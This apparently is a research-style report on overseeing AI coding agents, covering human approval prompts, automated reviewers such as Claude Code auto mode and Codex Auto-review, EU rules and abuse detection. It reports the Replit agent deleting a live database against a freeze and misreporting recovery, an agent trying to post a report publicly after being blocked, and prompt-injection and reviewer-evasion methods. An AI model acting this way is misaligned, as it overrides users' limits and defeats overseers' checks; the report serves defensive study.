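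The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, but an agent can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. A schedule that minimises time could let such an email go out between two checks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. An operator could use the model to decide when to show users an agent's progress, and an approval gate to hold actions that nobody can undo.

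### What deployed systems use

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 widely used agent systems, as of April 2026, and found that 15 supported approval of actions during a run. Sixteen let people set the agent's scope, such as the files, tools or networks it can reach, and 14 supported written policies. Many systems combine these methods. The survey relied on public documents, so it may have missed some controls, and the counts don't measure how many users turn the controls on.

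By November 2026, new interactive Claude Code sessions started by default in a mode where a separate model reviews actions instead of the user. The survey's conclusion that every system kept people involved in security decisions is therefore already less true of daily use.

Written policies also vary in strength. Software enforces some of them, while others, such as the CLAUDE.md file where Claude Code users write instructions, are text that the model reads and may fail to follow.

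### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though he had declared a freeze on code changes. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing." The freeze and the request to see changes first were both instructions to the model, and no approval gate enforced them.

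The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it. Since the agent was wrong about the recovery, its claim that it panicked is weak evidence too. Wang and colleagues attribute the incident to settings that gave the agent write access to the live database during development work.

A rule denying all changes to the live database during the freeze would have stopped the deletion, as long as the agent had no other way to reach the database. The simplest way to enforce such a rule is to give the agent a password only for a separate development copy. A gate that showed Lemkin the exact command and the name of the live database would probably have worked too, because he had just forbidden any changes, but only if he read the approval prompt.

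Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began to separate development and live databases automatically, which amounts to a deny rule. It also improved its recovery tools and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. Recovery tools also affect how actions are sorted, because a deletion that the operator can reliably reverse needs less protection than a permanent one. The operator has to test the backups to find out whether a deletion is reversible, since Lemkin's agent was wrong about this.

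## How well people judge the actions they are asked to approve

An approval gate protects the user only if the reviewer notices the rare action that should be refused. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's ordinary permission prompts. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer, which checks whether each action fits what the user asked for, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

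### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

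Anthropic also compared the testers' decisions with the automated reviewer's for each command. The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused six that it had allowed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

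A gate that required approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only slightly more than the automated reviewer stopped alone. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. They refused six, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

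Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed the same. In the earlier example of an action with an expected loss of $10, a prompt would save $1.70 at the testers' early rate and 50 cents at their later rate. Answering the prompt costs $2, more than it saves at either rate.

The decline fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early in the session. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what an automated system produces, is another likely cause. Someone who trusts the agent may approve its first request without checking.

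The testers also worked in a test environment, where a destructive command threatened none of their own files. A developer whose own database was at risk would probably catch more such commands. It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in a chart caption, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

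Anthropic sells the product that the comparison favours, and the announcement doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated reviewer stopped harmless ones in the experiment, even though a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found it easy to believe that people stop reading repeated prompts, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

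Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The model found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages also don't apply to the many sessions that weren't flagged.

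People did much better in a study without company funding. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to answer a prompt for every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions (40%) and refused the rest.

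The answers depended heavily on the action. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have wanted the phone call, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

Yan's participants had an easier task than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of their prompts asked them to approve overreaching actions, and none had to answer more than 18. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command in sessions that could run past 50 prompts, which is closer to a developer's working day. Both experiments used artificial tasks, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes as a common limitation of research on oversight.

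### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. In an earlier post, it put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, but even in the second case, about a quarter of all users had a rule that let the agent run almost anything.

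The 97% approval rate is possible whether or not people are paying attention. Suppose that ten of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. One user reads them all and refuses nine of the dangerous ones, plus 291 harmless ones to have the work done differently. Another refuses 300 at random, which stops an average of 0.3 dangerous actions. Both have an approval rate of 97%. A perfect reviewer who refused only the dangerous actions would approve 99.9%, so a higher approval rate can go with better judgement. To tell these users apart, an operator has to know which actions were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

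Users reject 39% of plans, so they do push back when they object to something. But a plan contains many choices, and a user can dislike one without thinking it dangerous. A permission prompt often covers one small step in work the user has already agreed to. Some of the gap between 3% and 39% therefore comes from what the agent proposes rather than how carefully people read.

Developers also say they read selectively. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim and 21% that they approve by default. But 77% said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. People may overstate their care in a survey, but a third still said they had become less careful over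 time.

Some approvals are also provisional. In the same survey, 74% of respondents said they review the agent's changes themselves, and 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop it when necessary. Approving an edit and reading it an hour later is not necessarily careless, because version control can restore the file, but later review cannot undo an email that sent a customer list to a stranger.

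Switching the checks off is harder to defend, because the user can no longer refuse a particular action. It can still be reasonable inside a sandbox or on a computer with nothing valuable on it, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of the sessions without checks ran in such places. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises as they use it more. That could reflect justified trust, fatigue or both.

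Switching off approval prompts appears to contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give users enough information to decide. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

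### When a permitted step completes a forbidden sequence

Sometimes the approval prompt shows the action accurately and the reviewer still can't tell what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

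The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send email and the file name is ordinary. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. A reviewer could discover this from a full log of the agent's actions, but would have to notice the copying step, connect it with the attachment and remember the original restriction.

Hossain and colleagues tested four interfaces for presenting such requests with 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer used one interface and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions. The simplest interface showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of every step.

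The fourth interface contained the same facts as the third but linked them. In the invoice case, the reviewer read that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending the attachment would give the auditor those rows. The interface highlighted the steps that supported this statement and let the reviewer open them. It did not label the request a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the consequence with the restriction.

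| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, reviewers who saw the statement of consequences approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often than those who had only the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. With only 20 people per interface, a few unusually careful volunteers could have produced the difference. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

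The statement of consequences didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, far more than in ordinary work. If only ten of 10,000 requests were unsafe and people responded as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the statement of consequences would stop about three more unsafe actions. It would also take about 47 more hours of reviewers' time and lead them to refuse about 580 more harmless requests. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers or deletions, but not for every file an agent wants to edit. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because people who rarely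 see an unsafe request may stop reading the additional evidence.

### Designing prompts that people can judge

These results favour asking for approval less often. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session, one of them harmful, and the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the reviewer must approve every action and the harmful one is equally likely to come at any point, the reviewer catches it 8% of the time. If the reviewer sees only the 20 actions rated riskiest, and these include the harmful one 70% of the time, the reviewer catches it about 12% of the time. Asking about only 20 actions is better as long as they include the harmful one more than about 47% of the time.

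A 12% catch rate is still poor, so an operator can't make a dangerous action safe just by removing other prompts. Choosing the riskiest actions is also difficult. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had reviewers label 125 deliberately difficult agent actions as risky or not. Their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Turan also modeled a reviewer who tires. In the model, safety improves and then worsens as the gate refers more actions to the reviewer. The model assumes fatigue, so it can't show how strong the effect is in practice.

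Attackers could also exploit reviewers' fatigue by having an agent send many trivial approval requests before the harmful one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate such attacks. A cap on requests per session would limit them, provided the agent stops at the cap instead of continuing without approval.

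Yan found that fewer prompts don't by themselves make people more careful. Another 35 participants in that study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules (81%), which postponed most of the decisions.

These participants received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who answered every prompt. Participants had approved nine in ten of the overreaching actions that went ahead when prompted about them. Yan's study can't establish why this group was more lenient, and some people in the group joined in a later round without random assignment. Still, an operator who wants rules to protect users should probably set firm refusals for the worst actions itself rather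 than rely on users to set them.

Showing the exact arguments improves any remaining approval prompt with little delay. In Hossain and colleagues' study, it added seven seconds to the median decision and was associated with a fall of almost 12 percentage points in unsafe approvals. For a command such as "python3 setup.py", the prompt also has to show what the script would change.

An approval request should show any restriction the user set, in the user's words. A person who wrote "summary totals only" an hour ago may not remember it when asked to approve report.csv. The study can't show how much this reminder alone helps, because the interface that added it also added the full log.

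Reviewers also need a way to check the information in the prompt. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent. In one session, the agent's log listed three items added to a food order, and the participant believed the log although the browser showed only two. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues' interface takes its facts from a separate record of the agent's tool calls and their effects, never from the agent's own description.

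A clearer display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster but not noticeably more accurately, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A false statement of consequences could also make people too confident. In a separate test of 120 forbidden steps, the program behind Hossain and colleagues' interface detected 107, missed seven and could not decide on six. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the study did not measure whether people notice a false one.

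Earlier research found similar problems with security warnings. Hossain and colleagues review studies showing that few people read the permission screens when they install an app, and that many accept a consent dialog because it looks like others they have accepted. The design of a warning also strongly affected whether people heeded it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, found that only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them. They concluded that a warning should interrupt the user's work and be quick to verify.

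### What the EU requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include some systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. A coding agent isn't high-risk under the Act merely because it can delete files.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the Act's text as amended in July 2026, requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, detect unexpected behaviour and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the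 setting in which people use it.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. The experiments support this concern, since unsafe approvals varied widely with what the prompt displayed, and a reviewer could not have learned what was in report.csv from a warning about automation bias.

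The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. Its strictest approval rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

None of this applies yet. The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies can follow to show compliance were not ready. By October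 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

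## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a second model answer the approval prompts that people tend to click through. Anthropic announced auto mode for Claude Code in March, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89%. Independent researchers have since found kinds of work on which it does much worse.

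### How auto mode reaches a decision

Auto mode first applies the user's rules for allowing, asking about or denying actions. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. File reads and most project edits then pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to the reviewer. The reviewer is a general language model that follows written instructions. According to Anthropic, the default model by late 2026 was Claude Sonnet 5.

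In the March design, the reviewer first makes a quick check, answering only yes or no to whether it should block the action. It is instructed to block when in doubt. If the answer is no, the action runs. If the answer is yes, the reviewer gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Because only that final instruction differs, Claude Code can reuse nearly all of the cached text, which makes the second check cheaper.

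The reviewer compares the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. The rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unfamiliar code and bypassing other people's review. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. For example, a user at Anthropic asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this, because the job could belong to someone else.

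If the agent writes a script and runs it, the reviewer judges the script's contents as well as the command. When an agent delegates work to another agent, the reviewer checks the assignment before the second agent starts. Without this check, the assignment would look like a user request even if the user never asked for it.

### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of those calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that it owns the files it wants to delete.

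Prompt injection usually arrives through tool results. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website. The reviewer never reads the file, so the instructions in it can't influence the reviewer directly. The reviewer does read the agent's command, and can refuse it because it would send the passwords to an address the user never mentioned. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to suspicious ones.

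Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it also read the explanations and results. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

Without tool results, the reviewer can't check facts that the agent got from its tools. If the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't determine whether a search returned that ID or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing information from other sources. The reviewer now also reads the user's CLAUDE.md instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and passes the result to the reviewer.

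### Refusals, retries and consent

When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

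After the automated reviewer refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying until the reviewer made a mistake. If the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries three versions of a dangerous action has a 43% chance of getting at least one through. With 20 tries, the chance is 98%.

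Reaching the limit no longer ends an unattended run in Claude Code. It did in March. By late November, Claude Code still refused the action but let the agent continue, according to its documentation.

A user can lift many blocks by giving consent in the conversation, but has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, to allow a force push, which overwrites a project's shared history, the user has to name the branch (the version of the code) it would overwrite, not just tell Claude "you can force-push". The consent normally covers one action. To send secrets outside the organisation, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

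Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push". The reviewer rereads the conversation at every check, so a limit can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always apply.

### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
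|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check makes auto mode usable for long tasks. An agent doing only harmless work would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 actions with the quick check alone, and after about 5,000 with both checks. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, adding the reasoning check prevents about 810 false refusals but lets through one additional dangerous action.

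The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. The 95% confidence interval, by Wilson's method, runs from 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, and so leaves out any that were too subtle for anyone to notice.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When one user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer took this as consent to a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Users must now word their consent more strictly, which addresses the same error, but the August announcement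 gives no new result for the 52 actions.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Because Codex already works freely inside its sandbox, Auto-review uses a separate agent to review only requests to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 were requests to go outside it. The reviewer approved 713 requests and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and the other three reached the user.

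If each prompt takes two minutes, as in the earlier example, the time the user spends answering prompts falls from 24 hours to six minutes. But the user sees only actions that the reviewer refused, so if one of the 713 approved actions was dangerous, nobody was asked about it.

According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. This access lets it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to hostile text that Anthropic's design keeps out.

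| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Reads tool results | No | Yes |
| Refusals before it stops the agent or asks the user | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| Overeager actions caught | 83% of 52 real ones | 90.3% of a synthetic set |
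| Ordinary actions refused | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

These error rates don't show which reviewer is better. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, and the refusal rates cover different kinds of action. OpenAI's 0.9% also isn't strictly a false-alarm rate, because users sometimes approve requests they should have refused.

Auto-review caught 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It caught 90.2% when the tests also included deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

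Trębacz and colleagues also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. In their own tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It is also not a defence against a scheming model, one that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions. The researchers recommend other monitoring for this risk, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

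### Evidence from real sessions and hired testers

Anthropic's strongest evidence from ordinary use is the non-randomised comparison described earlier, which found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged manual ones. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but the announcement doesn't give the number of sessions in each group.

It also doesn't give the share of sessions that were flagged in each mode, which could reverse the result. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 1% of the manual sessions and 3% of the auto mode sessions. The flagged sessions would then include 63 with serious harm under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. But auto mode sessions may involve more work, in which case a comparison per action would be more favourable to auto mode than one per session.

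Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. On new attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original reviewer had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across old and new attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on new attacks is better evidence of general improvement, because Anthropic could have tuned the reviewer to the old ones.

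Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes an unresolved problem of when a reviewer should block a risky change. The reviewer can block it when the agent writes it, which stops more harmless work, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it, which leaves fewer chances to prevent harm.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection attacks. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

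| | Without automated review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without auto mode, so the test gives little evidence of how much the reviewer added. The benefit is clearer for Codex, where successful attacks fell by more than two-thirds with review. Some of that drop may come from the sandbox, which the mode without review lacks. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and OpenAI updated Auto-review soon after the test.

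The zero successes in 720 attempts are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the attempts repeated the same 72 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, up to about 4% of such attacks could still work, and a determined attacker can search for the ones that do. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a researcher named Rehberger reported in August 2026 that an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded in three of five runs.

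### Unclear requests and hidden effects

Auto mode does much worse when the user's request is vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 system administration requests that made the goal clear but left open the exact target, the extent of the change or its risk. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

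Auto mode missed unauthorised actions partly because it doesn't review edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of all actions. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often edited the file that records the system's state, which could have the same effect. In clean-up tasks, auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

The reviewer also did badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which is no better than chance. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they suggest that the reviewer has little basis for its decisions when the user hasn't said what is allowed.

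Harm can also be hidden in a program that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the user asks an agent to deploy a project by running a tool in the project's folder. The tool also overwrites the project's source code. Auto mode approved the command, which was exactly what the user had requested.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer. On 682 risky coding tasks, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's own reviewing model might have done better, but it would also have lacked the facts it needed.

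The researchers' alternative, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox without network access before the reviewer decides. The reviewer then gets a short report of what the command changed, which files it read and where it tried to connect. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the previous state. When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in reviewer with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the ordinary risky tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on those with hidden harm.

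Caper also rarely stopped legitimate work. For each task with hidden harm, the researchers made a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. Inside Claude Code, Caper blocked 2.0% of the twins. When the researchers' reviewer had only a prediction of what the command would do, it blocked 61.8% of them.

The method suits commands whose effects stay on one computer. It can't undo an email or a payment, and a malicious program could detect the sandbox and delay its harmful actions until later. Wu and colleagues did not test the method against attackers who knew how it worked.

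### Whether only people can supply intent

Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that people are indispensable to these decisions. Users' instructions are too imprecise to judge every action against, and some of the missing information is only in the user's head. A better model can't work out which of two databases the user meant if nothing in the conversation indicates it. The kind of attack that deceives a model can also deceive another model that judges it. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer that people state their intent directly, through approvals and rules, such as one that lets the agent read only the project folder.

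They also appealed to industry practice, writing that none of the 21 systems in their survey relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That claim was already doubtful, because auto mode came out in March and the survey ran to April, and it is now clearly out of date. Auto mode has become the default in Claude Code, and Anthropic offers a similar mode for its browser agent. OpenClaw, one of the 21 systems, has an automated reviewer that refers an action to a person only when it can't safely approve it.

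The argument that automated reviewers don't know the user's intent has held up better. Auto mode's most common error is misjudging what the user agreed to, and it did no better than chance on Ji and colleagues' vague requests. But users who know what they want can still fail to notice when an agent departs from it. The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, though they presumably didn't want them to run. Users can state their intent at the start, through clear instructions and firm rules, and have a model check each action against them.

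Wang and colleagues accept that current approval prompts work badly, but argue that designers should improve them instead of removing human approval. They point to browser security warnings, which people heeded more often after researchers simplified them and made them rarer. Better prompts also help with agents, but people in Hossain and colleagues' study still approved 24% of unsafe requests with the best design.

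A reviewing model can be deceived, as OpenAI's own tests and Rehberger's attack show. A reviewer that is sometimes deceived can still prevent harm, and people are easy to deceive too. But an attack that deceives a default reviewer may work against everyone who uses it, whereas careless users make different mistakes.

Wang and colleagues propose that models decide the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to people. Auto mode and Auto-review do this only in part, because they involve the user only after a refusal. Their worst errors occur when they mistakenly treat the user as having consented and approve an action without asking. A reviewer could instead ask the user whenever consent is implied but not stated. This would catch more of these errors but also bring back some of the prompts that users stopped reading.

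### Decisions the companies leave to people

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. It describes auto mode as an improvement for users who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who review every action carefully. Users can write rules so that chosen commands always prompt for approval, and organisations can require the same for connected services. Manual mode is the default for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

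OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its guide to permissions, recommends the more cautious default of starting with human approval for most tasks. Users of the desktop app have to enable Auto-review before they can select it. Codex's requests to operate other applications on the user's computer always go to the user. If the automated reviewer refuses an action, the user can approve one retry of it, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse again.

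Snowflake, a data company, has a similar reviewer in its coding agent. The company's *Permission modes* warns against using the reviewer as the only control in sensitive environments. If the reviewer fails to answer, Snowflake's agent asks the user, while Claude Code generally refuses the action, which is safer when nobody is there to read a prompt.

Some of Anthropic's customers keep similar actions under human review. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each tool call by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails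 or Slack messages to other people.

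## Detecting abuse across conversations and accounts

Filters and approval gates check one exchange or one session at a time. Abuse detection compares many of them, so it can find evidence that no single exchange contains. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a China-based studio with more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised the people on its apps as human, but Claude ran about three-quarters of the profiles. Each conversation on its own looked like part of an ordinary role-play or companion service. The studio deceived customers through what it told them and how it charged them, neither of which was visible in any exchange.

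Two biology researchers described in the same report used Claude to redesign toxins, mostly for medical purposes. Anthropic's biology filter let most of this work through, because the company designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons. The wider record was more worrying, because one of the researchers used Claude to write quarterly reports for a state research programme and told it to keep the descriptions of a toxin and a viral protein vague. None of this proves that either researcher intended to make weapons. Anthropic banned both accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region.

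### From scattered signals to an investigation

The operator starts by collecting signals, such as content flags from its filters, the timing of requests, payment details, network addresses and repeated prompt structures. In a 2026 advisory on the large-scale copying of American AI models, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Operators also get leads from outside their own systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources, and OpenAI also acts on reports from users.

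The operator then looks for accounts that belong to the same operation. A shared detail is stronger evidence the rarer it is among unrelated accounts:

new odds = old odds × (share of related pairs with the match ÷ share of unrelated pairs with the match)

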